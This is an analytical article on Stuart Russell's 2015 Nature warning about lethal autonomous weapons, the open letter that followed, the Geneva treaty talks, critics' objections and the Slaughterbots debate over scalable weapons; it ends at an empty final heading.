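# Stuart Russell's 2015 warning in Nature about autonomous weapons

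## What Russell wrote in May 2015 and the debate he entered

"Take a stand on AI weapons" is a short comment in which Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, warned against weapons that choose their own human targets. Nature published it on 28 May 2015 as one of four pieces under the title *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence*. Russell wrote that if states kept developing such weapons, they would end up with so many small, agile, lethal machines that people could not defend themselves. He argued that AI and robotics scientists were therefore obliged to take a position.

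The comment drew attention partly because Russell had co-written the leading AI textbook. People remember the comment largely for what came after. In July 2015 he and others published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He later developed the comment's closing scenario into the claim that these machines would be weapons of mass destruction. The treaty talks he described were still going on in 2026.

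### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Russell uses the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. If the targets include people, it is a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), the term diplomats use. His example is an armed quadcopter that searches a city for enemy fighters and attacks the ones it finds. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones do not qualify, because humans make all their targeting decisions. The same aircraft could therefore count as autonomous or not, depending on its software.

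In a later memoir of his years in arms control, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell compared the weapon to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but the program chooses the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera detects, which its operator could not have known at launch. A weapon does not have to be conscious or malicious to fit the definition.

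Welsh (2015), in *Battle lines drawn around the legality of 'killer robots'*, reported that states at that spring's UN talks had no agreed meaning even for "autonomous". Palestine and Pakistan were ready to count existing drones as lethal autonomous weapons systems, while Denmark and the Czech Republic maintained that no such systems yet existed.

### How Russell came to the subject

The public debate was then less than three years old. Human Rights Watch had called for a pre-emptive ban in a November 2012 report, and in April 2013 it and other non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which it coordinated. Stephen Goose, who directed its arms division, explained in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the campaigners modelled their strategy on the movements that had won treaties against landmines, cluster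 munitions and blinding lasers. Governments moved quickly by diplomatic standards. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and works by consensus, agreed to take up the issue, and they held their first talks in May 2014.

Human Rights Watch had emailed Russell in February 2013 to ask for his support. He had sat on one of the organisation's regional committees and spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but the request puzzled him. The email suggested that robots might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. Russell replied that computer scientists could perhaps start with a professional code of conduct that forbade them to design algorithms able to decide to kill humans. He came to think that the campaign's focus on accidental targeting was a strategic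 mistake, and his comment in Nature already emphasises other concerns.

The CCW then invited him to Geneva as an expert. On 13 April 2015 he spoke in a session on technical issues, alongside the computer scientist Andrea Omicini and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had helped to shape US policy on these weapons. The running order is on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) meeting page, *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*. In Nature Russell calls the Geneva meeting the third major one under the CCW, but it was the second Meeting of Experts, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). UNODA dates the third to April 2016. Perhaps he counted the annual meeting of November 2014, at which states agreed to continue the talks.

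Mark Gubrud, a campaigner who covered the week for The New Atlantis (2015), wrote that Russell's account of the technology scared the diplomats. Russell told them that the metal humanoids seen in films would be slow and ineffective compared with what engineers could soon build. He also criticised the whole discussion for focusing on near-term weapons instead of where an arms race would end. He made that question central to the comment he published six weeks later.

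### From existing parts to military programmes

Russell began by arguing that AI and robotics had already produced the separate abilities an autonomous weapon needs, including perception, navigation and tactical decision-making, and that engineers had only to combine them. He concluded that deployment was feasible within years, whether or not it was legal.

This put him at odds with his own allies as well as with governments. Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates had spoken of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. The British delegation told the Geneva meeting that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist". Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Britain had in mind a machine that could work through the questions a military targeting staff asks before a strike. Russell's definition requires only that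 the machine select and attack targets, which it can do without good judgment.

Russell cited two programmes of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, as a sign of planned uses. Under Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), which DARPA (2014) opened to bidders in December 2014, researchers were to write algorithms that would let small aircraft fly through rooms, stairways and corridors without a remote pilot. The agency wanted to spare troops and rescue teams from entering dangerous buildings. The first phase finished in spring 2017, according to DARPA's *Fast Lightweight Autonomy*, and teams carried out second-phase flights in a mock town in Georgia in June 2018. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes the aircraft's tasks as scouting before a mission and looking for earthquake survivors. Neither task requires a machine to decide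 whether to attack, so FLA supports Russell's point about components but is little evidence of planned uses.

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) is the better evidence. DARPA (2015) announced its aims in January, complaining that most military drones needed constant control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, plus many analysts, which severely limited the "scalability" of drone operations. CODE was meant to supply software that would let existing aircraft work as a group where an enemy disrupts communications. Russell described it as a plan for teams of aircraft to carry out every step of a strike when jamming prevents contact with a human commander.

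In DARPA's own description, *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), a single human mission commander supervises all the aircraft as they find, track, identify and engage targets under established rules of engagement. The two descriptions are compatible only if the commander can supervise through instructions given beforehand, since nobody can veto a strike when the radio link is down. DARPA (2019) reported that in February 2019 a group of six aircraft met its mission objectives over the Arizona desert even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. According to Shephard Media's *US continues effort to harden UAVs against electromagnetic attack*, DARPA then handed the programme to the US Navy, whose air systems command was to continue it.

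### The legal tests

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, had no rules written for autonomy, though Russell thought it might still apply. Under that law, he wrote, an attack must be militarily necessary, it must discriminate between combatants and non-combatants, and its likely harm to civilians must be in proportion to the value of the military objective. He argued that all three requirements call for subjective judgment that would be difficult or impossible for the AI of 2015.

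Goose had made much the same case to AI researchers in January, pointing out that the US Air Force itself calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination". Russell testified in Geneva that machines had surpassed humans at recognising faces and gaits, but that this did not mean they could tell a fighter from a civilian.

The British government disagreed with Russell more about the future than about the present. It held that programming might one day count as an acceptable form of human control, that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties, and that states should not ban research into the possibility. Two of the legal experts at the meeting, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, argued that existing law was sufficient. Russell ties his legal point to current systems, so every improvement in AI weakens it. He seems to have known this. According to Welsh, he told the meeting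 that whether robots can comply with the law of war was the wrong question, and that the consequences of a robotic arms race mattered more.

Russell also cites the Martens Clause, which he describes as a ban, added in 1977, on weapons that violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause actually dates from 1899, when it appeared in the preamble to the Hague convention on land warfare. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to that year's Hague Peace Conference, and the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions restated it. "Ban" is also too strong. In the wording Russell quoted in 2022, people remain under the protection of those principles "in cases not covered by the law in force", and the clause does not mention any specific weapon.

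Delegates in Geneva were already arguing over the clause's legal force. Russia called it an integral part of customary international law. Greece said "We have our doubts" about whether so general a principle was enough to lead to new binding rules.

### A treaty or an arms race

Russell saw two ways for the talks to end. Within a few years states might agree on a treaty to limit or ban the weapons, as they had done with blinding lasers in 1995, or they might leave things as they were, and an arms race would inevitably follow. He did not justify the claim that a race would be inevitable, but Goose had explained how one could start. If even one country acquired the weapons, he argued, others might feel they had to follow to defend themselves.

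Others proposed intermediate measures. Scharre suggested that states negotiate "rules of the road" for armed autonomous systems, but Gubrud objected that such talks might legalise them. The United States wanted an interim document on how governments review new weapons. Russell's two-way choice leaves out both ideas. Supporters of a ban and their critics disagree in large part about whether such half-measures can restrain an arms race.

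Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and so was a party to the dispute, wrote the fullest account of what governments said. Her *Report on Activities* (2015) lists Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan as repeating their support for a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine as supporting one for the first time. Germany and Japan did not back a ban, but Germany ruled out acquiring weapons that would decide over life and death without any possibility of human intervention, and Japan said it would not build them.

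Russell groups the United States, Britain and Israel together as the leading developers, and reports them as saying that a treaty was unnecessary because they already reviewed their own weapons for compliance with the law. Their positions differed more than that:

| State | What it told the April 2015 meeting |
|---|---|
| United States | Too early to decide where the talks should lead; kept open the option of acquiring the weapons |
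| Britain | Existing law is enough; no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons |
| Israel | States should keep an open mind about possible benefits; kept open the option of acquiring the weapons |

The United States took the most carefully hedged position. Speaking for its delegation, Meier (2015) said in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of LAWS. The directive requires approval by senior officials and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

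Many other governments preferred the phrase "meaningful human control", which refers to some required degree of human judgment over targeting. Russell correctly wrote that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant, but he overstated the agreement when he wrote that almost all states in the CCW agreed on the need for such control. Wareham counted 18 states that expressed interest in the concept, out of 32 that spoke in the opening debate. France found it too vague, and India said its doubts had deepened. China warned against assuming that silent states were in favour. Even Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it was confused by the term.

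Some delegations took the phrase to mean that a person oversees each attack as it happens, while others thought that limits set by a person in advance might be enough. A system like CODE, if cut off from its commander, would fail to meet the stricter reading but could meet the looser one.

### The overriding concern

Before giving his own view, Russell summarises arguments that others had raised, most of which had come up in Geneva. One argument for the weapons is that they could reduce civilian deaths by attacking only combatants, and doing so more precisely than soldiers. Israel made a similar argument when it said that prudent use might promote compliance with the law.

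The other arguments are against autonomous weapons. Pakistan feared that a state that risks none of its own soldiers might go to war more readily. Terrorists could use the weapons on civilians, and Iraq told the meeting that Islamic State forces had already bought armed drones on the black market. The philosopher Patrick Lin argued that a machine that chooses whom to kill may violate human dignity even if it obeys every rule of war. Amnesty International worried that the technology could also spread from armies to police forces.

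Russell endorsed none of these as decisive. He thought the overriding concern should be the technology's probable endpoint. He expected the lasting limits on autonomous weapons to be physical ones, such as range, speed and payload, rather than shortcomings in the AI. Smaller machines cannot fly as far, but they manoeuvre better and are harder to hit. Even within those limits, he foresaw platforms deployed "in the millions" that would leave people "utterly defenceless".

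This scenario is compatible with his legal argument that the AI of 2015 is too poor to satisfy the law, though the two may seem to conflict. They concern different times, and the endpoint does not require machines that can tell soldiers from civilians, because an attacker who means to kill civilians does not need them to. The best opposing argument does not rule out the scenario either, since weapons that are more accurate in the hands of a careful army do not restrain a careless or murderous one.

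Russell's argument is weakest on evidence. He does not estimate the cost, say who would build millions of machines, or discuss how defenders might respond. He states the outcome he expects in a few sentences.

The comment also doesn't use the terms "scalable" or "weapons of mass destruction", which people now use to discuss the scenario. Russell wrote in 2022 that he had reached the idea of cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction while preparing for Geneva. That may well be true, but in Nature he described weapons in the millions without classifying them that way. He was not alone in his concern with scale, which DARPA had listed among its reasons for starting CODE.

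### What he asked of scientists

Russell ended the comment by arguing that AI and robotics researchers had a duty to take a position on autonomous weapons, as physicists had done on nuclear weapons, chemists on chemical agents and biologists on the use of disease in war. He said they should debate the question at their conferences, have ethics committees study the arguments, publish position papers and put the matter to a vote of their professional societies. He wrote that doing nothing was a vote for continued development.

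Russell does not say what the position should be. His preference is clear, and in Geneva he had argued that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI, but the comment contains no draft ban and no call to sign one. Goose had been blunter in January, when he asked the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main societies, to oppose the weapons publicly. Russell's version left room for undecided colleagues and gave them a procedure for deciding. It also relied on the hope that a vote by computer scientists would influence defence ministries, and the only support he offered for that hope was the precedents from other sciences.

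The three companion pieces have little to do with war. In *Shape the debate, don't shy from it*, Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, complained that hyped headlines leave the public afraid of robots, and urged researchers to explain their work themselves. Her advice is in some tension with Russell's forecast, a page away, of defenceless humanity. Russ Altman of Stanford wrote about fair access to medical AI and the need for such systems to explain their output to doctors and patients. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon described robots that ask people for help with tasks they cannot do alone. The physicist Max Tegmark drew attention to the set in *AI Ethics in Nature* (2015), on the website of his Future of Life Institute, and singled out only Russell's contribution.

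## The open letter of July 2015 and the first objections

In his Nature comment, Russell had asked scientists to take a position on autonomous weapons. Two months later, on 28 July 2015, he and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at National ICT Australia, announced an open letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. Its signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

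The letter was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015). Walsh helped launch it, and the Future of Life Institute helped organise it. Russell traces the letter more to the April meeting in Geneva than to his Nature article. He recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that, after the meeting, supporters of a treaty within AI saw that they would need "more than PowerPoint presentations" to win the argument.

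### What changed between the two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has four paragraphs, and the first largely repeats the wording of Russell's comment in Nature. It again describes deployment as "feasible within years, not decades" and autonomous weapons as a "third revolution in warfare", after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Live Science's *Killer Robots Need Regulation, Expert Warns* had quoted both phrases from the comment in May. The letter also reuses the comment's example of an armed quadcopter, but changes its targets from enemy fighters to "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria", which could include anyone.

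The letter also makes the earlier appeal to other sciences more specific. It credits chemists and biologists with supporting the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and physicists with supporting those against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

The letter calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", whereas the Nature comment left researchers to debate and vote. The letter also adds an appeal to the field's own interest, stating that most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. Russell had already tried this argument on diplomats. Goose recalled in Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, that Russell told the Geneva meeting that the prospect of such weapons was damaging AI's reputation.

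The open letter replaced the comment's picture of defenceless humanity with a comparison to the Kalashnikov rifle. Because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, the authors argued, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. Better AI does not weaken this argument, but it could weaken one based on the comment's three legal tests, which the letter left out.

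### Who signed, and what signing meant

In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people as signatories on 29 July. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Russell's 2022 memoir gives 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. In May 2026 the institute's page showed 34,378 signatures in all, more than a third of which had been added by the day after the launch.

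Newspapers focused on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, but the researchers' names are stronger evidence of opinion in the field. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, an early copy of the letter, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Norvig and several past presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

Signing the letter did not commit anyone to refuse military work. Russell told Keith Kirkpatrick of Communications of the ACM that a researcher could consistently argue for a ban while developing AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's AI attack. The signatures therefore show support for a treaty, which is easier to give than a promise about one's own research.

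### Whether a ban can work

Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, objected within days. He argued that nobody could prevent armed robots from existing because they differ so little from the robots everyone wants. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* quotes him as saying that buyers of delivery drones and armies both want quadcopters with longer endurance, bigger payloads and more autonomy, and that no government will stop that research. He concluded that the better aim was to make armed robots ethical.

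Walsh had already agreed, in The Conversation on the day of the launch, that a ban would not stop the technology, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon. He expected a ban to stigmatize the weapons and end their open sale. He pointed out that eye surgeons use the same technology as blinding lasers, yet no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers because of the treaty against them. He argued that regular armies would be unlikely to use a banned weapon and that terrorists would have to develop their own. Goose added that a ban should cover only research meant for these weapons or useful for nothing else, so it would not affect delivery drones.

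That answer works well for armies and arms companies, whose purchases and sales are hard to hide for long, but poorly for terrorists. In August Walsh himself described swarms of armed quadcopters as technology "practically on the shelves of hardware stores". If he was right, terrorists could build their own without much difficulty. The letter also proposes no way to catch cheats, although weapons as cheap as its authors feared would make cheating easy. Gubrud, who signed the letter, avoided the difficulty by playing down the threat from small groups. He told Kirkpatrick that the main danger was superpowers building up stockpiles, and a treaty has its best chance against those.

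Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Walsh answered him point by point in The Conversation:

| Galliott's argument | Walsh's reply |
|---|---|
| No robot kills without human involvement, because people design it and order its use | A sentry robot on the Korean border has a mode in which it finds and kills people by itself |
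| Navies already use guns that detect and destroy incoming missiles automatically | Those are defensive, and the letter covers only offensive weapons |
| The signatories' real fear is of sentient robots, which will never exist | The letter does not mention sentience |
| UN bans are virtually useless, because "bad guys" ignore them | Several bans have held, and stigma has limited the use of even those weapons whose bans some states break or have not joined |

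The third reply is right. In the first exchange, Galliott and Walsh are talking about different things. Galliott means that people remain responsible for what the machine does, which Russell would accept, while Walsh means that no person chooses the particular victim.

The second reply weakens the first. A gun that guards a border is defensive in any ordinary sense, so Walsh's example of a robot that kills by itself may fall outside the ban he was defending. Russell cited the same sentry on NPR and called the idea of robots hunting people "repulsive". He made a better distinction when he said that missile defences don't kill anyone. The letter did not define "offensive", which is the wrong word for separating machines that attack people from machines that attack missiles.

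Walsh has the better of the argument about past bans. He noted that anti-personnel mines were in use before their treaty and that 46 million have since been destroyed. But the precedents also show that a ban needs armies to decide they are better off without the weapon. Russell told Live Science that states gave up blinding lasers partly from disgust and partly from a "hardheaded practical desire" not to look after tens of thousands of blind veterans. The leading military powers had not made that decision about autonomous weapons, and Russell suspected that the Americans and British opposed him in Geneva because they wanted to keep their superiority.

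Walsh also exaggerated government support for a ban. He listed the German and Japanese ambassadors and, "for the time being", the US Department of Defense as supporters, though the delegations of all three countries had stopped short of supporting one in Geneva.

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, joined the critics that autumn, calling the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark reported in *Wallace defends AI weapons* (2015) that he, Russell and Walsh had written a response. Walsh's launch article offers a partial answer to the charge of danger, which is that armies could keep whatever defensive technology they liked. That helps a law-abiding state protect itself from a state that cheats, but not match it.

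By 2019 Russell had concluded that restating his position more forcefully was useless. He joined a small group of supporters and opponents that Tegmark brought together in Boston to consider a narrower ban, which would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. It would prohibit small anti-personnel weapons but let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thought this better than nothing, but feared it would establish the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit.

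### Whether the weapons could protect civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the most substantial argument against an immediate ban. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (2015), a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he attributed the persistence of war crimes to revenge, bad training, unclear orders, frustration and the pleasure some people take in killing. He argued that a robot could do better, partly for reasons that have little to do with intelligence: it does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target, and it feels no anger. It could also combine information faster than a person can, and report abuses by the soldiers around it. If such machines came to obey the law of war better than people do, he argued, there might be a moral duty to use them.

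Arkin did not think this was close. In the December 2015 issue of Communications of the ACM, he asked for a moratorium on development and deployment while researchers found out whether the benefit was real. Even after that, he would restrict the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, in wars between states where soldiers meet few civilians, and always alongside human troops. He was "not averse to a ban" if the research failed.

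Russell called the protection of civilians perhaps the most serious argument in favour of autonomous weapons, and granted that AI had become better at recognising targets since 2015. He answered that the argument assumes armies will use these weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. The number of civilians killed depends not only on the precision of each strike but also on how often the weapons are used, by whom and against whom. If a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike but its owners strike three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. A government that wants to kill civilians can also use the weapon's precision to find them.

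This defeats any argument that accuracy alone would reduce deaths. It does not defeat Arkin's proposal, because he wanted limits on where and how armies could use the weapons. The remaining question is whether such limits would last. Goose, who argued the other side in the same issue, expected commanders to break them in the heat of battle and manufacturers to mass-produce the weapons once states had accepted them as legitimate. Simpson, a former Royal Marines commando who later taught philosophy at Oxford, preferred regulation to a ban in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*. Hardly any army had such weapons in 2015, so both camps were predicting how armies would use them.

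Another answer to Arkin is that much of the benefit does not require autonomy. He and Walsh both cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin blames "scenario fulfillment", a psychological failing in which people read the evidence to fit what they already expect, and thinks robots could avoid it. Walsh told Kirkpatrick that AI could help prevent such mistakes by identifying targets more accurately while a person still decided whether to fire. Remotely piloted aircraft, like autonomous ones, also have no need to protect themselves. Autonomy adds speed and the ability to keep fighting when the radio link is down, but Arkin offered no evidence that either saves civilians.

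### Whether the letter's science was sound

In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) examined the letter almost line by line. They shared the unease behind it, but thought that researchers had used their scientific reputation to back claims that the science did not support.

The critics objected first to the word "autonomous", which people apply to a machine that reacts to a preset signal, a missile that steers towards a target it recognises, and a weapon that searches an area for a target. They wanted to ask instead which functions software performs and how it shares control with an operator. Walsh had already told Kirkpatrick that the vagueness was deliberate, because diplomats would need room to bargain over the definition. That reason is easier to defend for a petition than for a statement by scientists.

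The novelty of autonomous weapons is less obscure than Ganascia and colleagues claim, since they explain it clearly themselves. For centuries a soldier aimed at a particular target, but with an autonomous weapon someone writes a rule in advance and the machine finds whatever fits it. Their complaint that the letter confuses AI weapons with autonomous ones is sounder, since a missile can use AI to plan its route while a person picks the target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) avoids this confusion by treating lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a separate category.

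The critics asked how a machine could tell child soldiers from children playing at war when people cannot do so from the same photographs. They doubted that anyone could assemble the examples needed to train it, and thought such problems might delay the weapons indefinitely. But they were asking whether a weapon could obey the law, while the letter claims only that deployment is feasible "practically if not legally", and a machine that shoots the wrong people is still an autonomous weapon. In 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* described rapid development and deployment of military AI, and still listed poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among its risks. The rapid deployment favours Russell's timetable, and the poor reliability favours his critics' doubts about machines' judgment.

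The critics have a stronger case against the claim that autonomous weapons are "ideal" for killing a particular ethnic group. Such killing would require a machine to recognise the group's members, and the letter contains no evidence that one could.

Ganascia and colleagues also argued that the forecast contradicts itself, because if only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, they will not become as common as Kalashnikovs, just as nuclear arms have stayed with a few states. The comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons stayed rare partly because their materials are hard to get, a difference the letter points out, while software can be copied for almost nothing even if it is expensive to develop. They partly concede this by observing that civilian technology companies are now ahead of military ones.

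The claim that a ban already existed was wrong. It was based on misreading the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a ten-year moratorium, when the directive allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve.

The critics' historical argument is more damaging, and it counts against Russell's comment as well as the letter. German and French chemists developed the poison gases of the First World War, and the critics credit the later ban to public horror at the results, not to scientists. Many great physicists worked on nuclear weapons. Biology gives Russell a better precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson about biological weapons, and three years later President Nixon renounced them. But the scientists still needed a president who had come to believe that the weapons made his own country less safe.

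Ganascia and colleagues also insisted that scientists who speak publicly as a community must be sure their knowledge supports what they say. The signatories knew a great deal about how soon engineers could build the weapons. But their claim that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" once one major power pressed ahead was a forecast about governments, on which they had no comparable expertise.

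## From small drones to weapons of mass destruction

The open letter had compared autonomous weapons to Kalashnikov rifles. Six months later, in *Robots in war* (2016), an article for the World Economic Forum, Russell explained why he thought autonomous weapons were worse. A million rifles kill on a huge scale only if a million soldiers carry them, and it takes practically a whole country to support that many soldiers. But a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell called this scalability, and concluded that such machines would be a new class of weapons of mass destruction.

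He had been close to this conclusion on the day his comment appeared in Nature. In an interview from that day, Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, he guessed that an arms race might eventually bring the cost down to $10 each. The comment had given no price estimate. He expected people to try countermeasures, such as clouds of defending drones, but said only that "we don't want to find out" whether any would stop swarms of millions. The interviewer, not Russell, called such a swarm "an autonomous weapon of mass destruction".

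### One decision, many weapons

An attacker who wants to fly a thousand remotely piloted armed drones at once needs about a thousand trained operators who are willing to take part. If the drones are autonomous, one person can decide to launch them all. Software like DARPA's CODE, which lets one person supervise a group of aircraft, reduces the number of operators, but that number still grows with the size of the fleet.

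| Drones in the air at once | Operators, one per drone | Operators, one per ten drones | If autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | One decision |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | One decision |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | One decision |

The example counts only the people who guide the weapons. Others still have to make, store and maintain them, so Russell overstated the point when he wrote that a million autonomous weapons would need no support personnel. Even without autonomy, ten pilots can fly a thousand drones if each flies a hundred, one after another. Autonomy lets the attacker use them all at once and leaves hardly anyone in a position to refuse. Russell thought this would make the weapons well suited to repression, because a machine doesn't take bribes or respond to pleas for mercy.

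In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017), Russell compared autonomous weapons to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees. Once a machine makes the decision to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want". But he also said that anyone building only a few dozen weapons might as well have people fly them, because human pilots were still better. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), he granted that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would be little worse than small numbers of piloted ones. A single autonomous killing is therefore weak evidence for his scenario of mass killing.

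### Why he thinks they would be destabilising

Russell argued in his 2022 memoir that a conflict fought with autonomous weapons could grow from ten casualties to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear bomb. Other governments would then have no clear moment to step in. Rifles and artillery also allow gradual escalation, but an army that wants to kill a hundred thousand people with them has to mobilise first, which is slow and hard to hide.

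Russell also feared that attackers could select their victims by group. His examples were killing all males aged 12 to 60 in a city, or everyone of a particular ethnicity or religion. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a swarm would leave the city standing for the attacker to take over. Ganascia and colleagues had objected to the open letter on the grounds that a group's members can be hard to recognise. This objection applies to the second example, because a person's religion often isn't visible on camera.

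His third worry was that small groups would become able to kill as many people as states can. In 2016 he compared autonomous weapons to biological ones, which shift power from legitimate governments to terrorists and criminals. He thought relations between governments would suffer too, because a software update or a cyberattack could change the military balance overnight. Machines that fight other machines must also be unpredictable to avoid defeat, which makes them hard for their owners to control.

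### Slaughterbots

In 2017 Russell put the argument into a film. He told Crowder that a senior US defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the hostile software in the Terminator films. Russell had never worried about that, and he decided a film would make his real concern clear. He wrote a one-page outline, the production company Space Digital developed the script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for it.

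*Slaughterbots*, a film just under eight minutes long, premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva that November. In it, the head of a fictional arms company presents a tiny drone that finds and kills chosen people. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The film soon had millions of views, and many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why the meeting was discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

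The film's drones are all computer-generated, so it is an illustration, not evidence. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also ran a small drone company, made an independent rough estimate in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017). He concluded that mass production would not be difficult, even for a state as isolated as North Korea. But he thought autonomous weapons were inevitable, so he called for research on defences rather than a ban. He was especially worried about cities, where police cannot fire lasers or bullets into the air as an army can, and where a million-dollar defensive system costs too much.

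### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who had spoken alongside Russell in Geneva in 2015, was by now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. What he rejected were four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

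- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre was most scornful about the supposed lack of defences. He noted that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and ensnare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. But he also wrote that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. That is consistent with his third objection only if terrorists remain far less able than arms manufacturers to build autonomous weapons.

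Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They argued that the record of past treaties contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would not work. They also thought it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

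Russell had explained much of this to Crowder a few weeks before Scharre's article. Chemical weapons are low-tech, he said, yet the treaty against them works because it keeps large quantities off the market. He knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, although the Pentagon had been looking for one for more than a decade. Defensive drones might work, but they would need to be stationed almost everywhere an attack could come.

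Russell and Scharre disagreed less than their tone suggests. Neither thought a terrorist group could yet build a weapon of mass destruction in a garage, so both thought the danger depended on whether factories would mass-produce the weapons. Russell told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that a working prototype was already possible and that the barrier was mass production. Scharre expected that governments would not mass-produce the weapons for use as weapons of mass destruction, while Russell expected that they would unless a treaty prevented it.

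Scharre made the final reply in February 2018, in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He observed that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that also depends on politics and institutions. He predicted more and larger drone attacks by non-state groups, with greater autonomy, and cited a recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 home-made drones. But he thought it unlikely that such groups would reach a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". This prediction does not cover governments, which have their own factories.

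### Whether the term fits

Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, agreed with Russell, arguing that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they can exceed any casualty threshold. Russell acknowledged that people dispute the definition, but thought it self-evident that the term covers anything that lets a person type a command and kill a million people.

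Both define the weapon by its effect. This is reasonable, but it means that a single small drone, unlike a single nuclear bomb, is not a weapon of mass destruction. The term can apply only to a stockpile, and only if the owner can use much of it at once. An inspector could not tell from one drone whether it came from such a stockpile.

### The first reported uses

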